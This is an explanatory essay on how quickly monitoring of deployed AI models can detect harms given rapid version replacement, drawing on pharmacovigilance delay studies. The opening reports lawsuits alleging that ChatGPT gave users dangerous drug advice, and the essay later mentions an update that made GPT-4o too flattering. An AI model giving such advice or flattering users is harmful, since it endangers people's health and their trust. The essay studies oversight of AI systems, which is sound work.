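# How fast monitoring of deployed AI models must detect harms, given how often models are replaced

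## Detection delay, version lifetime and the comparison with drugs

Monitoring a deployed AI model means looking for harms that testing before release did not reveal. These harms are found slowly, because someone has to suffer one, connect it to the model and tell a person who can act. Meanwhile, providers keep replacing their models, so evidence that a model is harmful can arrive when hardly anyone still uses it. The harms of medicines are also found slowly. Drug companies and regulators have long monitored medicines for harm after they go on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance, and researchers have measured how much time it takes to find harms this way and how much is missed.

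A lawsuit over the death of a ChatGPT user was filed in October 2026, 256 days after OpenAI withdrew the model she had mostly used. Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, took the drug lamotrigine to control her epilepsy. According to her family, as Cara (2026) reports in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, Wan asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about lowering her dose, and it produced a 25-day schedule for stopping the drug altogether. By 10 February she had stopped. She died around 12 February, and the official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. She had mostly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, according to PPC Land. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, a day before a family friend found her body. Her parents sued on 27 October, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose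 of Medication*.

These are the family's allegations, not a court's findings. OpenAI's spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. The company gave nearly the same answer about Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died on 31 May 2025. His parents, who also sued after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, allege that the model had suggested he take Xanax on top of the herbal drug kratom, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

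In its notice of 29 January, OpenAI (2026) explained that it was withdrawing GPT-4o because most use had moved to a newer model and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The withdrawal was not prompted by advice about drugs. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025), so 0.1% was probably still some hundreds of thousands of people. Developers could also keep using the model through OpenAI's API, the interface on which other companies build their own products.

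The question is whether monitoring can find a harm, and the provider can fix it, while enough of a version's use remains for the fix to matter. A version is the combination of weights (the numbers that training produces), system instructions and safeguards that make up the model users interact with at a given time. The answer depends on the delay between harm and remedy and on the version half-life, which is the time it takes for use of a version to fall by half.

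### The chain from release to remedy

Eight events mark the way from the release of a product to the repair of a harm.

| Event | With a drug | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The drug goes on sale | The provider opens a version to users |
| First harm | A patient's liver fails | A user follows dangerous advice |
| Someone notices | A doctor suspects the drug | A relative finds the conversation |
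| Report | The doctor fills in a form | The relative complains or sues |
| Receipt | The regulator's database takes in the form | The provider or an agency logs the complaint |
| Signal | Analysts see too many such cases | Analysts see a cluster of similar complaints |
| Confirmation | A study supports the link | Testers reproduce the behaviour |
| Remedy | A new warning or a withdrawal takes effect | A change to the model or its safeguards takes effect |

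A signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to justify investigation. Detection latency is the time from the first harm to a confirmed signal. Total latency is the time from release of a version to a remedy that takes effect. With A for the time from release to first harm, D for detection latency, and R for the time from confirmation to a working remedy:

total latency = A + D + R

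Better monitoring mostly shortens D. Noticing can take up much of D because someone must discover both that a harm has happened and that the product may have contributed to it. Wan's friend found her within days, but the connection with ChatGPT had to be found in a history of more than 270,000 messages in English and Chinese.

GPT-4o shows how little time the sum can leave. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT for the last time 641 days after launch. If Wan's death had been the first harm of its kind, A alone would have taken up about 640 of those days. But Nelson had died 383 days after launch. If both deaths are the same kind of harm, dangerous advice about drugs, that harm had begun by then, with 258 days left. In practice there were fewer, because OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, in August 2025, and then restored it only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is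 retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

A depends on exposure rather than calendar time. Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, measured in doses, user-weeks or conversations. A harm that occurs once in 10 million user-weeks would happen about 70 times a week in a product with 700 million weekly users, and the first case should come within hours. In a product with 10,000 weekly users, the average wait would be 1,000 weeks. For a very popular model, then, A is often close to zero and nearly all the delay comes afterwards. Harms that build up over months of use, such as emotional dependence, are an exception because they cannot appear this quickly however many users there are.

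### Why testing before release misses rare harms

Even careful testing cannot rule out rare harms, and the limit depends on the number of users tested. Suppose each of n users independently has the same probability p of being harmed. The probability that none of them is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is at least 5% solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln (1 − p)ⁿ is close to −np, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n.

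If none of n patients has had a complication, the true rate may still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. This approximation, called the rule of three, is good for n above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of endoscopic operations.

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that studies during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants. If a harm occurs in none of 3,000 patients, its rate may still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among the first million people to take the drug. In official drug information, a reaction is rare if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and very rare if it affects fewer. A trial of 3,000 patients with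 no cases can't rule out a reaction in either category. If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 patients, a trial of this size has only about a 26% chance of including at least one case, and a single case would seldom persuade anyone that the drug was the cause.

If an AI developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate may still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If 700 million people each have one conversation a week, that rate would produce 210,000 dangerous answers a week. A test conversation costs far less than a patient in a drug trial, so the developer might run a million of them. If none produced a dangerous answer, the upper limit would fall to 2,100 a week. Lowering it to one a week would take 2.1 billion test conversations.

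The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Tests in both fields fall short of this, so they miss more harms than the formula implies. Drug trials tend to leave out patients who are very young or old, have other illnesses or take other drugs. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, argue that many risks of advanced AI models depend so much on context that they may appear only after deployment. Wan exchanged about 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025, and a set of short test questions does not represent such extended use well. Testers can compensate by writing deliberately hard prompts, which uncover failures faster than random ones. But the results then no longer estimate how often failures happen in use, and they cover only the failures that someone thought to look for.

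### How spontaneous reporting works

Harms that testing misses have to be found while the product is in use. The oldest method is spontaneous reporting, which relies on people choosing to report harms or on firms passing on reports they receive. A patient, relative or doctor who suspects that a drug has caused harm fills in a form with the patient's details, the drug and its dose, dates and batch number, any other drugs taken, what happened, and what the doctor did about it. In the United States, these forms go through MedWatch, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) programme, into a database called FAERS. The European counterpart is EudraVigilance. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients but mandatory for manufacturers.

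Each report records an adverse event, which is a harmful event after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. Analysts use a standard vocabulary called MedDRA to count the same reaction under the same term wherever it occurred. They look for harms that are reported unusually often with one drug. When they find such a signal, investigators ask whether the drug caused the harm. One classic test is whether the reaction stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when the patient took it again. The regulator may then change the label or take the drug off the market.

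Anyone can report anything, so the method can pick up harms that no expert expected. But the database doesn't count the people who took the drug without trouble, so reports alone can't show how common a harm is. It also misses harms that nobody reported. Active surveillance looks for harms in records of known users instead of waiting for reports, which fills both gaps where such records exist. Gailmard and colleagues cite an American example, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, as evidence that repeated analysis of incoming data finds signals faster.

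Drug safety is a better source for measuring detection delay than aviation, although pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than 2 million reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975 (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). US law has required drug companies to report adverse reactions since 1962, the reports follow a common format, and researchers can obtain them. Launches, label changes and withdrawals all have dates. Because drugs stay on sale for a long time, the record also includes harms discovered only after many years. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on volunteers and press reports, and Wei and Heim judge that they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

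### Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it breaks

The comparison with drugs holds best for the steps that depend on people. Someone who is harmed must suspect the product, know where to report it and think reporting is worth the effort, and there is little reason to expect chatbot users to be much better at this than patients. Other possible causes are usually present too, such as an existing illness or a second drug. Nobody fully understands how an AI model produces its answers, but this is not a decisive objection to the comparison because, as Balendran and colleagues point out, the precise mechanism of some widely prescribed drugs is also unknown.

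The comparison with drugs fails first because AI models change more often. A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, so a report from its tenth year on sale adds to the evidence from its first. Twelve reports about a drug over four years all concern one substance, while twelve about a chatbot might be spread over six versions, with two reports each. A model can also change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did in April 2025 when OpenAI rolled back an update after deciding that it had made the model too flattering.

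That episode also shows an advantage of hosted models, which is that a provider can change one for everyone at once, while a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients' homes. An AI provider can also often see its product being used, which a drug company cannot. And if someone has kept the model version, testers can rerun a harmful conversation many times, whereas it would be unethical for a doctor to repeat a harmful treatment on a patient.

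Harms from AI are in one respect harder for people to notice and report than harms from drugs. Most patients know which drugs they take, but the victim of an AI-assisted fraud, such as the $25.6 million case Wei and Heim mention, may not have used the model or ever learn that one was involved. On balance, the drug record is probably a fair guide to how long people take to notice and report harm to themselves, but a weaker guide to the later steps, where an AI provider could be much faster.

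### Proposals for adverse event reporting in AI

The idea of borrowing from drug safety began in health care. Balendran and colleagues trace the term "algorithmovigilance" to a 2021 proposal by Peter Embí, a professor of biomedical informatics. In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, Embí (2024) uses it to mean the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues adopt five practices from drug safety: studies after approval, case reports, standard terms, assessment of causes, and publication of known harms. They criticize existing practice for consisting mostly of statistical tests for changes in data or error rates, plus automatic logs that lack the clinical context of an error. They would let patients, clinicians, hospitals and developers all file reports.

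Gailmard and colleagues extend the argument to general-purpose models. They write that regulators know much less than companies about what goes wrong and don't have the staff or money for licensing or regular audits, whereas a reporting system can start small. They would require reports only for a narrow class of severe events and accept voluntary reports of the rest, because they think broad or vague requirements leave the agency with too many poor reports. Where an agency already runs a suitable reporting system, they would use it, so an AI failure in a medical device would be reported to the FDA.

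Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine industries and are more doubtful about copying any one of them. The aviation system works partly because NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it, and because reporters get confidentiality and some legal protection. When the railways tried the same design, 23 of 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim also see a conflict between learning from incidents and holding firms to account, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer reports. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. This conflict matters for chatbot providers, who already face dozens of lawsuits. Yet complaints will probably reach the companies first. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10%.

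Their most useful suggestion for faster detection is to collect near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. By one estimate, health care has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI also had 300, a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have a near miss about once in 33,000, and monitoring could in principle detect the problem before anyone was hurt. But people have even less reason to report an event that did them no harm.

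Balendran and colleagues want every report to record the version of the AI system. This is hard for chatbots because users may be able to name the model but do not know which system instructions and safeguards were in force that day. The provider would have to add these details to the report. Without them, an analyst with twelve similar reports cannot tell whether they concern one version or six, or whether any of those versions is still in use.

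## Measuring how long a model version stays in use

A version's time in use can be counted from its release until a successor is released, the provider retires it, or most users have left. GPT-4o had been out for 451 days when OpenAI released GPT-5, and for 641 days when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, by which time most users had already left. The decline in use matters most for monitoring, because a remedy protects only people who still use the version. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because companies announce releases but seldom publish how many people use each version.

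### The interval between releases

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists 29 major releases by five companies between April 2024 and March 2026, compiled to test how share prices react to AI news. The average gap between releases was 83 days for OpenAI (nine releases), 99 days for Anthropic (seven) and 162 days for Google (five). The table gives the main releases from 2025 onwards, with the approximate time until the same company's next major release.

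| Version | Released | Next major release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | 3 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 1 month |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 3 months |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Claude 4, May 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 months |
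| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 8 months |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 3 months |

The interval depends on the kind of release one counts. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, added about 1.8 new models a day in 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). The investor Tomasz Tunguz counts about 20 releases a month from the major laboratories alone, with large improvements roughly once a quarter (Tunguz (2026), in *model release exhaustion*). A leading model stays the best for an average of 41 days, according to his second post (Tunguz (2026), in *the ai colander*).

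None of these figures measures when people stop using a model. A developer whose application works well on an old model has little reason to change it because another company has released a better one. By Tunguz's count, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models that were not the state of the art. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text, and the usual unit for measuring use.)

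### Formal retirement

A model's retirement date can come long after most users have stopped using it. GPT-4o's share of ChatGPT users had fallen to 0.1% before OpenAI withdrew it. If nearly all of them once used it, that share had halved about ten times. The date also depends on the channel, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers.

Developers also stop using models that are still available. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from developers' applications to hundreds of models, so it can see which ones they choose. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026), most traffic to Anthropic's Opus models went to version 4.1 in October 2025, to 4.5 in January 2026 and to 4.6 in April, when 4.7 already had nearly a quarter of the traffic. The older versions stayed available throughout, but developers moved to newer ones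 because switching usually takes only a change of settings.

Access can also end early for reasons unrelated to how much a model is used. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it on 12 June to comply with a US export-control directive. In four days it had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Access resumed on 1 July, so measuring the model's life only up to its first withdrawal would give three days, which is too short.

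### The six-week half-life

In November 2026 Vercel put the half-life of AI models at about six weeks, a figure that appears in the headline of Cawley (2026), *Teams are moving to new models*. The underlying finding is about teams, meaning customers of Vercel's gateway. *Ještě nedávno to byla špička, dnes už ji vývojáři opouštějí*, an article on the Czech technology site CDR.cz, reports that three-quarters of the teams that used a model at its peak popularity had stopped using it four weeks later.

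These figures seem inconsistent. If a quarter of the teams remain after four weeks, their number has halved twice, so the half-life is two weeks. The most likely explanation is that the six weeks are counted from release. A typical model's use peaks in its first month, so if the peak comes four weeks after release and use halves two weeks later, the total is six weeks. The six weeks may instead describe traffic, which would fall more slowly than the number of teams if the heaviest users stay longest. CDR.cz does not define the figure clearly enough to tell. Six weeks may therefore be too long a half-life for the decline after the peak, at least among developers who are eager to try new models.

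The figure also comes from an unusually busy autumn for model releases. In October 2026, more than half of the gateway's requests to language models went to versions that had been available on it for less than 60 days. Before September, that share had never passed 30%. About half of the teams using at least 10 million tokens a month changed their most-used model during October, and 60% of those switched to a different company's model. The half-life would probably be longer in a period with fewer releases.

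Vercel's data cover developers' traffic, not consumer chat, though by Vercel's classification consumer applications accounted for 63% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026. The developer of each application decides when to switch models, and the people using it may never know which model they are talking to.

In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the provider chooses the default model and can switch everyone at once. GPT-4o's use probably stayed high for more than a year, then fell sharply within days when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. If OpenAI switches its users in the same way at each release, the gaps between releases are a better estimate of how long a model stays in use in consumer chat than Vercel's figure. For the GPT-5 series, that estimate would be one to three months.

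### Models that stay in use

Older models often keep a small share of users for a long time. CDR.cz reports that seven in ten teams Vercel tracked still used a model at least ten months old, although most gave it only a tiny part of their work.

Some teams still depend on old models. In Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for mid-August to mid-November 2026, 10.2% of teams used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.0% used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both small models released in 2025 that had successors on the same list. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the main model, measured by tokens, for 3.7% of all teams, which is more than half of the teams that used it. These teams are probably small customers with one application that nobody has had reason to update, and such applications are unlikely to have anyone watching them for harm.

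OpenRouter's data allow a rough estimate of how long the most loyal users stay. In *The Cinderella "Glass Slipper" Effect*, Aubakirova (2025) tracked users grouped by the month they started using a model. Almost 35% of those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later. Roughly 40% of the May 2025 group for Claude 4 Sonnet remained after four months. If each group shrank by a constant percentage each month, their half-lives were 3.3 and 3.0 months, about twice Vercel's figure.

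Both groups were exceptional. People who started using the same models in the autumn left much faster, and for models such as Llama 4 Maverick no group stayed. The method also tends to produce long half-lives, because Aubakirova counts users as retained if they return in any later month, even after a gap and however little they then use the model. Three months is therefore closer to an upper estimate for developers than to a typical value.

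### Changes without a new name

All these figures are for named models. Borri and colleagues, for example, treat Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as separate models, but count Opus 4.6 as one model whatever Anthropic might have changed within it. A change to the system instructions (standing text that the model receives before the user's messages) or to a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, can also alter what the model does, so it starts a new version just as new weights do. A named model that stays in use for six months may therefore go through a dozen versions.

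Some companies mark changes to a deployed model. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash separately from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, where the number is probably a date. Others change a model without any sign, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it rolled back in April 2025.

Developers who build applications on a model write their own system instructions and may add their own filters, so a single model runs as many different versions at once. The largest customers of Vercel's gateway, those with more than 10 million requests a month, each use 35 models on average, sending simple requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. About 3.5% of requests succeed only after the gateway reroutes them because the original route failed. A user who complains about such an application may not be able to identify the model, let alone the version.

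An analyst who pools data from different versions can miss a harm that began with an update. Suppose a model has the same number of users for 12 weeks and harms 1 in a million of them each week. After week 8, an unannounced change raises the rate to 4 in a million. The average over the 12 weeks is (8 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 12 = 2 in a million, which is only double the original rate even though the actual rate quadrupled. But splitting the data at every change leaves too few reports on each version to analyse.

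A workable compromise is to count a new version only when a change could plausibly affect the harm being studied. A new filter for medical questions starts a new version for someone studying dangerous advice about drugs, but usually not for someone studying insecure code. This requires a dated record of every change, which only the provider can keep for its own weights, instructions and safeguards. The method can still miss relevant changes because updates can have unexpected effects, as when OpenAI unintentionally made GPT-4o more flattering.

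### Open-weight models cannot be retired

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. It can stop hosting the model itself, but other firms can continue to host it, and anyone with a copy can run it privately. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which also lets others modify and redistribute the model. Each modified copy is another version, and Z.ai may not know it exists.

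These models now account for much of the traffic on both services. OpenRouter reports that their share of its tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that they made up 56% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, but only 14% of estimated spending. Much of this traffic is cheap automated work, so the models' share of tokens overstates the share of people affected.

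Use of an open-weight model still declines when something better appears. In Vercel's data, GLM 5.2 took 76% of its model family's June tokens in about two weeks. But no gateway records the use of private copies, so a decline in gateway data may partly reflect users moving the same model to their own computers. The measured half-lives of open-weight models are therefore best read as minimum estimates.

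### The decay formula

If use of a version halves in every period of length h, then after a time t it has halved t/h times, and

share of use remaining = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of six weeks, the share remaining after four weeks is 2^(−4/6), or 63%. The table also shows half-lives of three months, which is close to the figure for the most loyal OpenRouter users, and six months, which might suit a consumer product that changes its default model slowly.

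| Half-life | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 63% | 25% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 81% | 53% | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 90% | 73% | 50% | 25% |

At 26 weeks, a version with a six-month half-life retains ten times as large a share of its peak use as one with a six-week half-life. The time t is counted from the peak, so it excludes the weeks when a version is still gaining users. If the half-life stays constant, the formula also gives the share of total post-peak use that is still to come at time t. A fix that arrives 12 weeks after the peak can affect 25% of post-peak use if the half-life is six weeks, and 73% if it is six months.

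The formula assumes a constant half-life, and it can mislead in two ways. The first occurs when total traffic is growing, because a model's share of traffic can then fall while its use falls more slowly or even rises. Tokens on Vercel's gateway grew by 29% in June 2026, a rate at which the total doubles in about 12 weeks. If a model's share halves every six weeks, it falls to a quarter in those 12 weeks. A quarter of twice the traffic is half the original amount, so the model's use has a half-life of 12 weeks. Harm depends on the amount of use, so a provider should fit the formula to use rather than market share.

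The long tail of customers who leave slowly matters even more. Suppose that 90% of a version's use at its peak comes from customers who leave with a half-life of six weeks, and 10% from customers with a half-life of a year. After 26 weeks, use has fallen to about 12% of its peak, compared with the 5% that the simple formula predicts. After a year it is still at 5%, about twenty times the prediction. The slower group accounts for nearly half of all use after the peak, and 37% of all use after the peak is still to come at 26 weeks.

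## Splitting the delay into stages, with the drug record

A dangerous drug usually stays on the market for years. An AI provider could shorten only some of the stages of this delay, so the total alone is a poor guide to how fast AI monitoring could be.

### Launch, first report and withdrawal

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization (WHO) records, textbooks and medical journals, and found 462 products that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of suspected harm. For each product, they noted the year of launch, the year the harm was first reported, and the year of the first withdrawal in any country. The table gives the median for each interval, with the range for the middle half of products in brackets.

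| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

Three years is 26 times the six-week half-life that Vercel reported for AI models.

The first interval covers A, the time from release to first harm, and the early part of D, when someone notices and reports the harm. The second covers the rest of D and all of R. The data can't separate A from the wait for a report, because they don't show when each drug first harmed a patient. Onakpoya and colleagues think the gap between a reaction and its first appearance in print is too short to affect their results much. That seems doubtful for harms that look like ordinary illness, such as heart attacks, which doctors may see for years without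 suspecting a drug.

The median delays for the two stages, 4 and 3 years, sum to 7 years, but the median from launch to withdrawal is 10 years. This can happen because the medians of stages need not sum to the median of the total. Suppose three drugs wait 1, 4 and 12 years for a first report, and then 9, 3 and 1 years for withdrawal. The stage medians are 4 and 3 years, but the totals are 10, 7 and 13 years, with a median of 10. Anyone estimating total latency for AI models should therefore add the stages case by case, or add the stage means, which do sum to the mean of the total.

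### Why earlier reports did not speed up withdrawal

Onakpoya and colleagues plotted the time from a drug's launch to the first report of harm against the time from that report to withdrawal, and found no relation, even among drugs launched after 1960. The total time from launch to withdrawal fell over the decades, which they attribute mostly to earlier first reports.

A first report is often one doctor's account of a few patients, which can raise a suspicion but rarely settles it. For 71% of the products, case reports were the best evidence available before the first withdrawal. How long it then takes to act depends on whether more cases or a formal study appear, what other treatments exist, and how much risk the regulator accepts. The wait may be longer after an early report, because few patients have taken the drug by then and further cases come slowly.

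Regulators also reach different decisions about the same drug. Of the 462 products, 179 left the market in only one country and 43 left it worldwide. Rawson (2016), in a *Drug safety* reply to the study, points out that some of the 179 may only ever have been on sale in one country. But Rawson also gives a clear case of disagreement, in which Europe and New Zealand withdrew the diabetes drug rosiglitazone while the United States, Canada and Australia kept it on sale under tight restrictions.

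Rawson sees no reason why the two intervals should be linked, since doctors may take years to recognise a reaction that then leads to withdrawal within days. The reply's main objection is that old drugs distort the medians. More than 40% of the products went on sale before 1961, 23 of them before 1900. When Rawson grouped the same products by launch date, both delays had shrunk:

| Launched | Median from launch to first report | Median from first report to withdrawal |
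|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 20 years | 16 years |
| 1961–1975 | 8 years | 5 years |
| 1976–1990 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1991–2013 | 1 year | 1 year |

Part of this fall is because the data stop in 2013. A drug launched in 2008 can appear in the table only if it was withdrawn within five years, so its delay has to be short. For example, suppose that nothing has improved, and that half of all dangerous drugs leave the market within 10 years of launch, half of the rest within the next 10, and so on. The median delay among the drugs already withdrawn would be 9.6 years in a study that ends 50 years after launch, 6.8 years in one that ends after 20 years, and 2.3 years in one that ends after 5. The one-year medians for recent drugs are therefore probably too low. One to three years is a fairer range for the wait between first report and withdrawal.

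### From approval to the first safety action

Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, examined all 528 new active substances that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. Covering every approval made it possible to measure how common withdrawals were, which a study of withdrawn drugs alone can't do. By October 2013, 22 of the 528 (4.2%) had left the market, nearly all for safety reasons. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 1,271 days, about three and a half years, and the range was 231 to 7,750 days.

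Eleven of the 22 withdrawn drugs first received a serious safety warning. Their median time was 907 days from approval to warning and 329 days from warning to withdrawal. That second interval ranged from 23 days for the cholesterol drug cerivastatin to 3,117 days for the slimming drug sibutramine. If an AI model's use halved every six weeks after a warning, 68% of its post-warning use would still be to come after 23 days, but only 0.4% after 329 days.

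A warning can protect patients too, so the time to withdrawal overstates the time to a first remedy. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and safety communications from the FDA. Of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 had at least one such action, and the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years. That is longer than the 907 days in Canada, probably because Lexchin's figure covers only drugs that were later withdrawn, and the worst harms tend to appear sooner.

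In 2007 a US law gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. To see whether safety actions came sooner after the law, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, studied 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019. Among drugs with a first action within five years of approval, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. Shorter follow-up for newer drugs cannot explain this fall, because every drug was followed for at least five years. But the comparison leaves out harms that took more than five years to prompt a first action, and over the whole follow-up the change was not statistically significant.

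Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first safety action, although the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 28. The researchers' explanation, which AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* quotes, is that harms are hard to detect when few people use a product. If N people use it, r is the yearly rate of harm per user, and investigators need k cases before they act, then

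average wait for k cases = k / (N × r) years

If a drug harms 1 in 10,000 users a year, investigators who want three cases will wait an average of 6 years with 5,000 users and about three weeks with 500,000. Unreported cases lengthen both waits.

### Harms missing from these studies

All these delays come from harms that someone eventually found. A drug with an unrecognised harm is still on sale and counts as safe, and the 506 substances that stayed on the Canadian market may include several such drugs. Unrecognised harms have the longest delays, so leaving them out makes every median too short.

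Short follow-up has the same effect. Lexchin followed the newest drugs for little more than three years. Synthetic salmon calcitonin, a hormone treatment for bone loss, had been approved in Canada for 21 years when a cancer risk ended its sale on 1 October 2013, the last day of Lexchin's follow-up. A study ending one day earlier would have counted the drug as safe. An older JAMA study, cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, found that half of new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's launch.

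Follow-up of an AI version effectively ends when its users leave. If a version was in use for three months and no one recorded a harm, it may have been safe, or its provider may have replaced it before anyone detected the harm.

### Legal deadlines and late filing

The law sets a firm deadline for one step, passing reports to the regulator. The US regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) gives a manufacturer 15 calendar days from first receiving the information to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, meaning that the label does not list it. All other reactions, including serious ones the label already lists, go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for three years after approval and yearly after that. The company has 30 days after each quarter, or 60 days after each year, to send them. A report can therefore reach the FDA about four months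 after the company received it, or 14 months for an older drug.

In the European Union, companies have 15 days to report serious drug reactions and 90 days to report others, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025). Since September 2025 the agency has sent automatic monthly notices about late reports, starting with the 20 companies that file the most reports. European medical device makers have two days to report a serious public health threat, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*.

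Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events*, checked more than 1.6 million drug reports against the 15-day rule. Manufacturers submitted about 10% late, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015), and reports of deaths were more likely to be late. The researchers suggest that companies may spend longer checking reports of deaths, though the rule allows no extra time for this.

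Medical device makers in the United States have 30 days to report an adverse event, and their record is worse than that of drug makers. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, 9.1% took longer than 180 days, and the rest had no usable dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes the undated ones, and only about 600,000 were demonstrably late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of those, so a regulator could prevent many late reports by focusing on a few companies.

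Fifteen days for filing is still only about 1% of the Canadian median of 1,271 days from approval to withdrawal. The reporting rules don't affect how long a patient or doctor takes to suspect the drug, and they set no deadline for deciding what to do about it.

Analysts have to recognise a signal after reports are filed and before that decision, and the length of this stage is poorly measured. Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya noted in *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* (2020) that nobody had systematically studied the time from a report to the announcement of a signal. In 2025, *Performance of the Self-Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* still described information on when signals were first noted as very limited.

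### Rofecoxib, 1999 to 2004

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long each stage can take for a single drug. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, and Merck withdrew it 1,960 days later, on 30 September 2004, because it caused heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it by then.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, studied British family doctors' records and found a clear rise in cardiovascular risk only after three months of continuous rofecoxib use. The first cases among ordinary patients therefore probably came around August 1999.

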